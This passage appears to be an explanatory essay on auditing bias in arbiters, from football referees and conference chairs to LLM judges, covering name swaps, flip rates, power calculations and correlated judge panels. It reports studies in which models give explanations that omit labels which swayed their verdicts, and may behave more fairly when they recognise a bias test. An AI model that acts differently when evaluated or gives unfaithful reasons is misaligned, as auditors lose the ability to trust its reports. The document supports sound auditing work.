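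Their data gave the time of every pass, foul and throw-in, so they could estimate how long the ball had been out of play. They adjusted for this, for cards and substitutions, and for how far forward the losing team was attacking, since a referee may let an attack finish. The gap hardly changed, at 13.4 seconds (95% confidence interval roughly 10 to 17). Time-wasting therefore doesn't explain the bias in these leagues, and it probably doesn't explain all of the bias found earlier in Spain.

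The newer gap is about an eighth of the Spanish one. Békés and colleagues got a similar figure when they applied the older model to their own data, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference. They suggest that referees in Spain may have had less oversight in the 1990s.

Their case against a crowd effect rests on the empty stadiums, where the gap was only 0.99 seconds smaller. But the standard error was 5.08 seconds, so the crowd could account for anywhere from none to 11 of the 14 seconds seen in open stadiums. The evidence is too imprecise to rule out a crowd effect, especially since other studies found that the home advantage in cards shrank without a crowd.

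The evidence that the club matters comes more from which teams benefit. The gap was 23 seconds for hosts that finished in the league's top six and 10.9 seconds for other hosts. Békés and colleagues estimate that it reaches 29.5 seconds when the top club hosts the bottom one and disappears when the bottom club hosts the top one. Successful clubs also tend to have bigger stadiums, which could explain why Garicano and colleagues found more bias in front of bigger crowds.

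However, the study includes no direct observations of clubs putting pressure on referees. Referees may instead fear the headlines after a mistake against a famous team. That would also explain why small clubs get no help at home against big ones.

Even a bias concentrated where it could matter most may change few results. Békés and colleagues calculate that a team losing after 90 minutes gets at least a draw in 7% of matches, and that 30 extra seconds would raise this by 0.7 percentage points. They estimate the benefit to a top club at almost 0.4 league points per season, but they multiply by all 38 matches. A club plays only 19 at home, and about seven of those are within one goal after 90 minutes. Counting only those seven, the same assumptions give a benefit of less than a tenth of a point.

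### How clear cases dilute the evidence

Restricting the analysis to close calls also makes a bias easier to detect. In the earlier example of 10,000 disputes, the same 100 altered verdicts produce a tilt towards A that is 2 standard errors from zero in the full set and about 4.5 in the 2,000 close calls.

The 8,000 clear cases contain none of the favouritism and four-fifths of the random variation, which comes from which side happened to deserve to win. If a share *f* of cases are close and the arbiter is partial only in those, then

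standard errors from zero in close calls = standard errors from zero in all cases ÷ √*f*

Here *f* is 0.2, so the evidence becomes 2.24 times as strong. An auditor who kept the clear cases would need 50,000 disputes to get equally strong evidence.

The selection doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose reviewers label 3,000 disputes as close, but only 1,600 are, and the other 1,400 are clear cases that split evenly. A wins 1,580 of the 3,000, or 52.7%, which is 2.9 standard errors from an even split. That is weaker evidence than 4.5 standard errors but stronger than 2. But if an arbiter is just as partial in clear cases, dropping them discards good evidence.

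### Who decides which cases are close?

An auditor who lets the arbiter define a close call can lose the bias altogether. Suppose an arbiter marks essays from schools A and B with a pass mark of 60, and adds 5 marks to every essay from A. Independent markers give accurate scores, and each school has ten essays at every mark from 50 to 69. The auditor wants to study the essays that scored between 55 and 64:

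| Whose score defines the range | A's essays that pass | B's essays that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Independent markers' | 100 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| The arbiter's own | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The second row shows no bias because the arbiter's scores already include the favour. A's essays in that row are really 5 marks worse than B's, but they pass just as often. The same problem would arise in football if an analyst chose matches by their final score, because injury time can change it. Békés and colleagues chose matches by the score after 90 minutes, before the referee had added any injury time.

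Even an independent measure can make an impartial arbiter look biased if it is inaccurate, as noisy human scores can in tests of self-preference. When two cases get the same score, the one from the party with the stronger cases overall is probably better. An impartial arbiter who read the cases more carefully than the reviewers would therefore rule for that party more often, and an auditor who compared cases with equal scores would mistake this for favouritism.

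Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, tried to address this problem by studying ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers score each paper, and a senior academic called an area chair decides when the scores don't settle the outcome. They defined closeness by the reviewers' scores, so the area chair didn't determine which papers counted as close. Of 31,711 submissions from 2019 to 2025, 10,416 fell within half a standard deviation of the score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance.

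They split these papers into two halves. At equal scores, chairs accepted papers with no author from a top-25 institution less often than other papers, by 0.5 percentage points in one half and 1.6 in the other. Neither gap was statistically significant in a permutation test. In the 2026 data, which they had set aside as a fresh test, the gap was 2.8 points and was significant (p = 0.033). Reviewers' scores differed little between the groups, so any favouritism arose mostly in the chairs' decisions.

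ICLR is supposed to hide authors' names, but many authors post their papers online before the decision. The gap was 3.4 points among papers whose authors could be identified this way and 0.2 points among the rest. This suggests chairs responded to who wrote the paper, although authors who post early may differ in other ways.

To check whether the chairs had noticed quality that the scores missed, Ibrahim and colleagues compared the papers' later citations. Outsiders' papers, both accepted and rejected, received fewer citations than other papers with the same scores and decision. If chairs had held outsiders to a higher bar, those papers should have received more. This counts against a higher bar, but it isn't strong evidence of equal treatment, because prestige also attracts citations. Chairs may have used prestige as a rough guide to quality, as a baseball umpire may expect a famous pitcher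 to hit the strike zone. Hiding the names is meant to prevent this, even if prestige predicts quality on average.

LLM reviewers may have a similar tendency. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned institutions to papers and found that, in every field, models gave lower quality scores to papers assigned to less prestigious institutions. They did not test whether the penalty was larger for borderline papers.

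### Ambiguous cases and AI arbiters

The most direct evidence that AI bias grows with ambiguity comes from a study of simulated emergency calls. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 LLMs to rate the urgency of calls on a five-level scale. They wrote 15 pairs of calls in English and Mandarin. Some pairs differed only in whether the caller mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name, some in whether the caller described the suspect as a Black man, and others in whether a person was a man or a woman. Each model rated each version 30 times in each language.

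| Type of call | Scenarios | Average size of the shift | Shifts of half a level or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in progress | 6 | 0.015 levels | 0 of 132 |
| Unclear threat | 9 | 0.207 levels | 34 of 198 |

The models sent officers immediately when a caller reported a stabbing or a hostage, whoever was involved. The description of the people involved made more difference when the report was of someone loitering or an abandoned bag. A shift of 0.207 levels is equivalent to moving about one call in five up or down by one level.

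The shifts didn't consistently go against one group. In English, a reference to Islam raised the average urgency rating for an abandoned bag on the subway by 0.385 levels, but lowered the rating for a man loitering near a monument by 0.233. Much of that decrease came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lowered its rating by 1.67 levels. The models rated a report of being followed home as less urgent when it described the suspect as Black.

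The contrast between clear and ambiguous calls is less certain than it looks, because Guey and colleagues appear to have grouped the scenarios after seeing which ones produced shifts. Whether violence is in progress is a sensible dividing line, and a proper test would fix it in advance and use new calls. The reported significance is also overstated, because the 330 combinations of model, language and scenario come from only 15 scenarios. Finally, any added detail might change the rating of an unclear call, so a useful control would add a neutral one, such as the colour of the suspect's jacket.

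A second experiment, *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), tested how earlier verdicts affect later ones. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on computer code, forum comments and meals. They saw each item either alone or after 5 to 50 others, most of which had received the same verdict. The history shifted verdicts by 0.36 standard deviations on the items about which a model was most uncertain, and by 0.15 on those where it had given the same answer every time. Part of this difference may arise because a model that already rejects an item every time can't reject it more often. The effect would harm a party whose cases tended to follow a string of rejections, even though it isn't partiality towards anyone.

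Temkit also found that human judgements of which cases are close often don't match the variation in a model's answers. For 79% of the items that Temkit had labelled ambiguous, the model gave the same answer in every run. People who don't know the parties' identities are a safer guide to which cases are close than variation in the model's answers, even though they will select some cases on which those answers never vary. Variation is easy to measure, but a model that strongly favours A might rule for A all ten times in a case that could go either way, and the case would then look clear.

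The amount of guidance a judge receives should also matter, because criteria reduce its discretion. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight LLM judges ranked medical answers with and without five scoring criteria. Removing the criteria changed the order only of answers that were already close in quality. This version of the test used 100 questions, compared with 620 in the main one.

Bias can also vary by field. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), signs of authority such as credentials changed 10.9% of hiring decisions across 11 models, but almost none in education, customer service or criminal justice. The study attributes this to developers paying special attention to those three fields. The test cases there might also have been clearer, which would produce the same pattern. Demographic details changed no more than 4.7% of decisions in any field, within the study's 5% allowance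 for noise.

### Where to look in an AI arbiter's work

An auditor can apply the injury-time approach to several common tasks. These are proposals, not tests that anyone has reported:

| Task | Close cases | Comparison cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail marking | Essays that independent markers put within 3 marks of the pass mark | Essays at least 15 marks from it |
| Moderation | Posts on which trained reviewers split over whether they break a rule | Posts on which they all agree |
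| Ranking answers | Pairs on which human raters split | Pairs in which one answer has an obvious error |

The comparison cases help identify the kind of favouritism. If A's essays get 3 extra marks at every level, the arbiter has a general preference for A, though the extra marks change results only near the pass mark. If A's essays get extra marks only near the pass mark, the arbiter is probably responding to the stakes.

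A language model may not respond to stakes as a referee does, because it has no crowd to please and may not know the pass mark. The auditor can test this by having the model mark the same essays twice, once with the pass mark in its instructions and once without. High stakes may also make an arbiter more careful, as they seem to for baseball umpires on decisive pitches.

Near-ties matter most in rankings of AI models, because the leading models are often very close. Awuni and colleagues compared the 6.7-point lift that judges gave to their own model families with the gaps between models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers. Among the top ten, the median gap between neighbours was 1.09 points, and the lift was larger than eight of the nine gaps. A bias of that size could easily reorder models this close together, though they don't claim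 that the leaderboard is wrong, since it used other models and another judge. In their own data, changing the mix of judges on the panel altered the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons.

An arbiter can favour one party through decisions other than the verdict. A referee can help a team by adding injury time, without awarding it a goal. Similarly, an AI arbiter may ask one party for more evidence while taking the other's word, write a warning in a gentler tone, or choose a shorter suspension. Suppose a moderator removes 10% of reported posts from both large and small accounts, but suspends the owners of large accounts for three days and those of small accounts for seven. An auditor who counted only removals would miss the difference in suspensions.

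Comparing the suspensions alone can also mislead. If the moderator doesn't punish large accounts for milder offences, the large accounts it does punish will have committed worse offences on average, so giving them the same suspensions as small accounts would be lenient. The auditor should instead compare posts that independent reviewers rated as equally serious, including those the moderator left up, and count these as suspensions of zero days.

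## What does changing only the names in a case show, and does the arbiter admit it?

An auditor who compares different cases cannot be sure that they are equally strong. With an AI arbiter, the auditor can instead submit the same case twice, changing only one irrelevant feature, such as a party's name. No analyst can run this counterfactual test on a referee. If the decisions differ consistently, the name must be the cause, because nothing else changed.

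### Measuring the effect of a name

For scores, the usual measure is the average score change, which is the score under one name minus the score under the other, averaged over all cases. For verdicts it is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes. The flip rate needs a baseline, because models sometimes change their verdicts when nothing in the case has changed. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 claims under a woman's name, submits them again unchanged, and then submits them under a man's name:

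| Compared with the first run | Losses that became wins | Wins that became losses | Flip rate | Net change in wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name again | 60 | 60 | 12% | 0 |
| Man's name | 90 | 50 | 14% | +4 points |

Most of the 140 flips in the second row are probably random, since 120 verdicts changed when the auditor changed nothing. The evidence of favouritism is that 90 flips went one way and 50 the other. If the name made no difference, flips in each direction would be about equally common, and the standard error of the gap between them would be roughly the square root of the total number of flips, or about 12. The actual gap of 40 is 3.4 times the standard error. This is McNemar's test, which *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) applied to models' decisions on job, loan and university applications.

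An auditor needs both the flip rate and the net change, because each can miss a bias that the other detects. If a claim wins with probability *p* under one name and *q* under the other, the expected flip rate when the name changes is only (*p* − *q*)² higher than the average of the flip rates for repeats under each name. A name that adds 5 percentage points to the chance of winning every case adds only a quarter of a point to the flip rate, while the net change is the full 5 points. But if a name helps a party in half of the cases and harms it equally in the other half, the net change is zero.

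Many researchers use settings that make a model give its most likely answer every time. This removes most of the randomness but hides how strongly the model favours an answer, because a model that favours A in 55% of runs and one that favours A in 95% would both answer "A". Researchers can instead repeat each case many times at ordinary settings or read the probabilities the model assigns to each answer.

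The order of the options can matter more than the name. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested 12 models, several of which return a choice with a probability instead of text. Swapping the order of two answer options changed 0% to 73% of the choices, depending on the model. An auditor should therefore show the options in both orders, or a change caused by the order could look like an effect of the name.

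### The same job application under eight identities

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, obtained applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district through a public records request. They used the 801 applications that included both a résumé and a recorded interview, transcribed the interviews, and asked language models to rate each candidate from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

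They first calculated adverse-impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by another's. American regulators treat a ratio of 80% or less as a warning sign, and New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish similar ratios. When only candidates with a 5 counted as selected, GPT-3.5 chose Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. When a 4 was enough, it chose white applicants more often, and when a 3 was enough, it chose the groups at nearly equal rates.

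These ratios were too imprecise to support a conclusion. About 360 of the applicants were Black and 312 were white, and 23% of all applicants received a 5. Even if both groups had the same chance of a 5, luck would often produce a ratio from about 0.76 to 1.32, which includes values below the warning level. For the 80 or so Hispanic applicants, the range would be about 0.64 to 1.57. A larger sample would narrow these ranges, but a low ratio could still come from either bias or real differences in qualifications.

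Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. They changed the names, titles and pronouns, and replaced each candidate's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random. They also removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. When they asked the models to identify the candidates' race and gender, usually more than 90% of the answers matched the intended identity.

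Each application was now compared with itself under different names, so differences in qualifications cancelled out. Across eight models, women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally scored moderately higher than white ones. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, a later version of the study covered 11 models, and the differences were often just a few percentage points.

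The pattern held when the researchers changed the wording, added an instruction to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, or replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. In the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), they suggest that post-training meant to correct earlier biases may be the cause, but they didn't test this.

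Those models are now old, and newer ones seem to show less of this bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) changed the names in hiring, lending and medical cases given to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Black job candidates scored 0.047 points higher than white ones on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092). None of the study's 36 planned comparisons remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The cases also differed from the Texas applications, so the models' age may not fully explain the change.

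### Universities and nationalities

Developers have probably trained their models to ignore names that suggest race or gender, but they may have paid less attention to signs of status. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that had accepted half of them. They attached an invented author from one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities, then compared the ratings the same paper received with each invented author.

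They recorded two kinds of rating. One was the whole number the model printed. The other was an average of all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each. These are some of the results for accepted papers:

| Model | Rating | Higher with the stronger university | Higher with the weaker university | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | Printed | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
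| Ministral 8B | Weighted | 68.6% | 26.6% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Printed | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Weighted | 56.8% | 27.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Printed | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |

Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that training has taught the models to look neutral without removing their underlying preferences. A simpler explanation is that the models print only the most probable rating, which hides small differences. If a model assigns a 60% probability to a 6 and 40% to a 7, it prints 6, and its weighted rating is 6.40. If naming a weaker university changes the probabilities to 62% and 38%, the model still prints 6, but the weighted rating falls to 6.38, so the stronger university wins the comparison by 0.02 points. The weighted results therefore show a consistent preference, but not necessarily a large one.

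Even so, the preference can matter for papers near the acceptance line. The model QwQ 32B raised 21.4% of rejected papers above the line when they were attributed to a stronger university, and 17.5% when they were attributed to a weaker one. It lowered 3.2% of accepted papers below the line with the stronger university and 7.9% with the weaker one. Most of the papers it raised would have risen anyway, so only the differences of 4 to 5 percentage points are evidence of favouritism.

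Howell and colleagues found a similar preference in a study with more repetition, in which GPT-4o mini made 50 evaluations for every combination of author name, university and field. A less prestigious university lowered quality scores by about 1% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. As reviewer, the model also recommended rejection 7.2% of the time instead of 6.7%. All ten papers had already appeared in a leading journal, so few were close to rejection, and the effect on weaker papers could be larger.

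A label can have a much larger effect on political topics. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement from 0% to 100%, first with no source and then with nine sources, most of them false. When the supposed author was "a person from China", DeepSeek's reasoning model rated its agreement 6.2 points lower on average. On international politics, its ratings fell by 24.4 points, compared with 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

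In one case, the DeepSeek model gave 85% to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It openly gave the label as its reason, on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. A single pair could differ partly by chance, but the average for international politics covers 600 statements.

### Do the written reasons mention the label?

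The reasons an AI arbiter gives often leave out a label that affected its verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose one text from each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They labelled each text with a sentence about it, for example that it was written in 1950 or in 2025, and then swapped the labels.

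GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one. It also favoured answers credited to an expert, even an unnamed one. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when the first author was labelled a human expert and the second unknown, and 44% when those labels were reversed. Neither model mentioned a label in any of its explanations.

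The study defines its "verdict shift rate" as the share of verdicts that flip, but it calculates the net change. A figure of 30 points therefore means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed. The results also include shifts of 3 or 4 points, which could easily be due to chance with only 100 pairs.

A larger study by some of the same researchers, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six models and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. A positive shift in these examples means that the model favoured the newer date, the educated author or the Black author:

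| Judge | Texts | Label | Net shift | Explanations mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Date | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | Factual answers | Date | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | Stories | Date | 29 points | 5% |
| Qwen3 235B | Stories | Education | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | Factual answers | Ethnicity | −3 points | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Factual answers | Ethnicity | 0 points | 25% |

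Despite the study's title, some judges did mention the labels. On average across all labels and judges, they did so in about 10% of explanations for factual answers and 2% for stories. Mentioning a label didn't mean that it had changed the verdict. Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in almost half of its explanations for factual answers, although ethnicity had little net effect on its choices. Gender had little effect on any of the judges, and none of them mentioned it.

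An explanation that doesn't mention the names isn't necessarily concealing their influence. The instructions for factual answers told the judges to consider correctness and clarity, which encourages explanations about the text. They also asked for the choice before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't have guided the choice. Asking a model to reason before it decides might reveal more, but this isn't reliable either. In simulated hiring decisions, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found racial and gender biases that did not appear in the models' step-by-step reasoning.

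A label can also change the explanation without changing the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) compared judges' explanations of the same pair of summaries with no labels, true labels, reversed labels and meaningless badges. The judges often adjusted their reasons to fit the label. They did so much less when they first had to record evidence from the text under each criterion and then score only from those notes. If the label is irrelevant, removing it is simpler.

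### Evidence from inside the model

Swapping labels across many cases shows their effect, but it can't show whether a label decided a single live case. A model's internal state may be better evidence of its real reason than its explanation is. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded these numbers while models scored the same answers with and without misleading additions, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful.

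They looked for a consistent difference between the two sets of activations to use as a direction. Adding this direction to the activations for an unaltered answer lowered the score as if the note were there, and subtracting it from the activations for an answer with the note returned the score to near its original level. Changes of the same size in random directions had less than a tenth of the effect. This is good evidence that the direction affects the score, although the note may also affect it in other ways.

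Xu and colleagues also used the activations to predict when a misleading addition would lower the score by at least one point out of ten. They tested the predictor on three sets of questions that they hadn't used to build it. Given one case whose score was lowered and one whose score was unchanged, it assigned the first a higher risk 82% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a language model that saw only the text was right 63% of the time. An auditor could use the predictor to choose cases for review, but it isn't accurate enough to overturn a decision by itself.

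Changing a model's internals can also reduce bias in hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* used such a change to bring gaps in interview rates below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%, with little loss of ability.

These methods require access to the model's activations. Xu and colleagues tested the scores of seven judges but could examine the activations of only three, all small models with downloadable weights. The developer of a closed model could do the same work, but a company that rents the model usually couldn't, and neither could a person who lost a dispute. The researchers also had to plant biases themselves to find the directions, so these methods could miss a form of favouritism that nobody has thought to plant.

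### Does the model recognise the test?

Two identical résumés with different names look like a test of discrimination, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. Finke and Casper's models sometimes wrote that they suspected a test. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) compared obvious tests with disguised ones by asking 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting financial help. The requests in the obvious tests differed only in their names. In the disguised tests, each person described a different hardship, and Lukk rotated the names so that every racial group had each hardship equally often. The average racial gap was $36 in the obvious tests and $121 in the disguised ones.

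This doesn't prove that the models were hiding a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran ran a similar comparison and added a control in which the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models ranked the applicants equally in every set of otherwise identical applications, whether race or a hobby differed. Equal treatment is the natural response to such applications, and this may also explain some of the difference Lukk found.

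Vohra and Ravikiran also showed the models the requests they had received earlier and asked what the purpose had been. Answering in their own words, the models described 89% of the obvious race comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the disguised ones. When choosing from a list of possible purposes, they picked a fairness test for 70% of the disguised race comparisons. They also picked it for 74% of similar comparisons with no racial difference, so the list itself probably suggested the answer. Neither question shows what the models recognised when they made the original decisions.

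Testers should show the arbiter only one version of a case at a time, so that it can't compare the two. An operator can go further by taking real cases, changing the names and sending the copies through its ordinary system with the usual instructions.

### Realistic cases and identities that leak

Using real cases also helps because a short, artificial test can miss a bias that appears in ordinary use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* gave models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, hiring tasks in which instructions against bias seemed to work. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, racial and gender gaps in interview rates reached up to 12%.

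Some of those models inferred a candidate's background from details such as the college. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, colleges and other obvious clues from their Texas applications, but a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text. Removing the clues also had little effect on the adverse-impact ratios. Writing style, past jobs and the facts of a case can all identify a party.

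A name swap understates favouritism when the arbiter can recognise a party from the facts of the case. Suppose an arbiter adds 5 points for a famous company, but in 60% of the company's cases it recognises the company whatever name appears. Changing the name then affects only the other 40%, and the average score change is 2 points. In Howell and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini initially identified who wrote six of the ten papers after the names were removed, even though the journal had published the papers after the model's training data ended. The model had probably seen earlier drafts and news coverage. The researchers reworded the titles and abstracts until it could no longer identify the authors.

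Vohra and Ravikiran point out that changing a name to suggest a different race can also suggest a different social class, so a difference in the arbiter's decisions may reflect either. Using many names for each group helps only if the names within each group suggest different classes.

### When is the label legitimate evidence?

A label's effect is favouritism only if the label should be irrelevant, which isn't always clear. A newer factual answer may contain better information, and a report that 87% of reviewers disliked an answer is some evidence that it is bad. In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' study, every model tended to give higher ratings to an author with 100 papers at top venues than to one with none. A reviewer who can't check every experiment might reasonably trust the more experienced author.

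Howell and colleagues reply that prestige carries no extra information when the papers are identical. This is true when comparing the two copies, but the model sees only one and may be unsure how good it is, so prestige could still help it judge. A stronger reason to disregard prestige is that reviewers are supposed to judge the paper, not the author. But in a refund dispute, the rules may allow an arbiter to consider a seller's earlier violations. Before running the test, the auditor has to determine from the rules what the arbiter may consider about the parties.

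An arbiter can show partiality even when it considers a relevant feature, if it gives that feature more weight for some parties than for others. The auditor could add the same past violation to otherwise identical cases involving large and small sellers. If the violation lowered small sellers' chances of winning by 12 percentage points and large sellers' by 5, the arbiter would be more forgiving of large sellers, even though it was right to consider the violation.

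### Why labelled swaps can miss family preference

Changing the label on an answer tests only how the judge responds to the label. A judge's preference for its own model family can come from the text. Awuni and colleagues found that much of this preference was associated with how predictable an answer was to the judge. If an auditor relabels a Qwen model's answer from "Qwen" to "Llama", the words stay the same, and so does their predictability. A Qwen judge might add 3 points for the familiar style under both labels, and the swap would show no change in score.

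Germani and Spitale found that actual authorship and the authorship label can even have opposite effects. Without any labels, Mistral's model agreed slightly more with its own statements than with those of other models. When they told it that it had written a statement, its agreement fell on average, whether or not it had. An auditor who tested only the label would have concluded that the model judged its own statements more harshly.

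To detect family preference, the auditor has to change the text or the judge. An unrelated model could reword all the answers, which would remove some of the familiar style but might also change their quality. Alternatively, the auditor could leave the answers as they are and compare scores from related and unrelated judges, as Awuni and colleagues did.

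## How many decisions does it take to detect a small bias?

A name swap or a comparison of matched cases can miss a real bias if the auditor uses too few cases. A test's power is the chance that it detects a bias of a given size, and auditors usually aim for 80%. Before collecting any cases, they can calculate how many they need to reach that level.

### A rule of thumb

Suppose an auditor has *n* independent claims from A and *n* equally deserving claims from B, and compares the arbiter's approval rates for the two sets. If both rates are near *p*, the standard error of the gap between them is √(2*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). The factor of 2 arises because both rates are uncertain.

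At the usual 5% level, the auditor reports a bias if the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. About 20% of the time, the observed gap falls short of the true one by more than 0.84 standard errors. For the test to detect the true gap *d* 80% of the time, *d* therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting *d* = 2.80 × √(2*p*(1−*p*)/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

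cases per party = 15.7 × *p*(1−*p*) / *d*², or about 16 × *p*(1−*p*) / *d*²

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, urged statisticians to memorise this rule for meetings where they have no tables to hand.

| Approval rates near | Gap to detect | Cases per party |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 1,600 |
| 50% | 1 point | 40,000 |
| 32% | 0.27 points | about 478,000 |

The last row uses the gap that Parsons and colleagues estimated for baseball umpires. Halving the gap quadruples the number of cases needed. For 90% power, Lehr replaces the 16 with 21, so detecting a one-point gap takes 52,500 cases per party.

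If the auditor knows what a neutral arbiter would do, only one rate is uncertain, so 8 replaces 16. For example, A should win half of the disputes between equally deserving sides. Detecting that A wins 55% takes 800 disputes, and detecting that A wins 51% takes 20,000. With the 10,000 disputes in the earlier example, of which A won 51%, a test would detect a tilt of that size only about half the time.

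A significant result from a study that is too small can also be misleading. With 1,600 cases per party, the standard error is 1.8 points, so a true gap of 1 point reaches significance only about 9% of the time. The significant estimates are all at least 3.5 points in size, more than three times the true gap, and about one in 15 identifies the wrong party as the favoured one.

An auditor can test an AI arbiter with far fewer decisions by submitting each case under both names. Only the verdicts that flip then add uncertainty, so the audit needs about 8*f*/*d*² pairs, where *f* is the flip rate. In the earlier name-swap example, 14% of verdicts flipped. At that rate, detecting a net change of 1 percentage point (*d* = 0.01) takes about 11,200 pairs, or 22,400 decisions, compared with 80,000 for two separate groups.

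### When decisions are not independent

The umpire study had 1.13 million judged pitches, more than the rule requires, but its 0.27-point gap was not statistically significant. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 0.17 points, whereas the same number of independent pitches, split evenly between the two groups, would have given 0.09. An uneven split would explain some of the difference. Pitches from the same game or pitcher may also resemble each other, so each would add less information than an independent one.

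The design effect measures this loss. If the data come in clusters of *m* decisions, and any two decisions in a cluster have a correlation of *r*, then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. Awuni and colleagues collected 48 judgments for each of their 194 prompts. If judgments of the same prompt had a correlation of 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, the design effect would be 1 + 47 × 0.1 = 5.7. The 9,312 judgments would then be equivalent to about 1,630 independent ones, and the standard error would be 2.4 times as large as if all the judgments were independent. A correlation of 0.1 isn't extreme, at least compared with education research, where the clusters are groups of students and most correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*.

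Collecting more judgments of the same prompts would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.1 between judgments of the same prompt, 194 prompts can never provide more information than 194 / 0.1 = 1,940 independent judgments, so the auditor needs new prompts. Less information is lost when every prompt is used to test both sides of the comparison, because any effect the prompt has on both sides equally cancels out. The loss then depends on whether the favouritism itself varies from prompt to prompt.

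Awuni and colleagues allowed for clustering by resampling whole prompts instead of single judgments when they calculated their confidence interval. Many evaluators don't allow for clustering. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical LLM evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. With standard errors that small, an interval labelled 95% would contain the true value only about 57 to 76% of the time.

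### Is a panel of models a panel?

Decisions can be clustered by arbiter as well as by case. A thousand copies of one model share the same bias, so averaging their verdicts removes only random error, as with repeated runs. Similarly, 40,000 decisions by one model give a precise estimate for that model but are a sample of only one from AI arbiters in general.

Different models are better, though by less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A model was wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Dividing the size of the panel by the design effect gives

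effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.391 = 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges of the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

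The majority of people may be wrong about an ambiguous sentence, and the models may share a sensible reading of it, which probably explains some of the correlation. But the nine judges were worth only 2.0 votes on a separate task with settled labels, where they chose the better of two answers. Asking them to reason first made their errors on the sentence task more alike. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may differ for newer panels.

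The evidence is mixed on how much it helps to choose judges from different developers. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used LLM judges to check labels for online shopping, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were still worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

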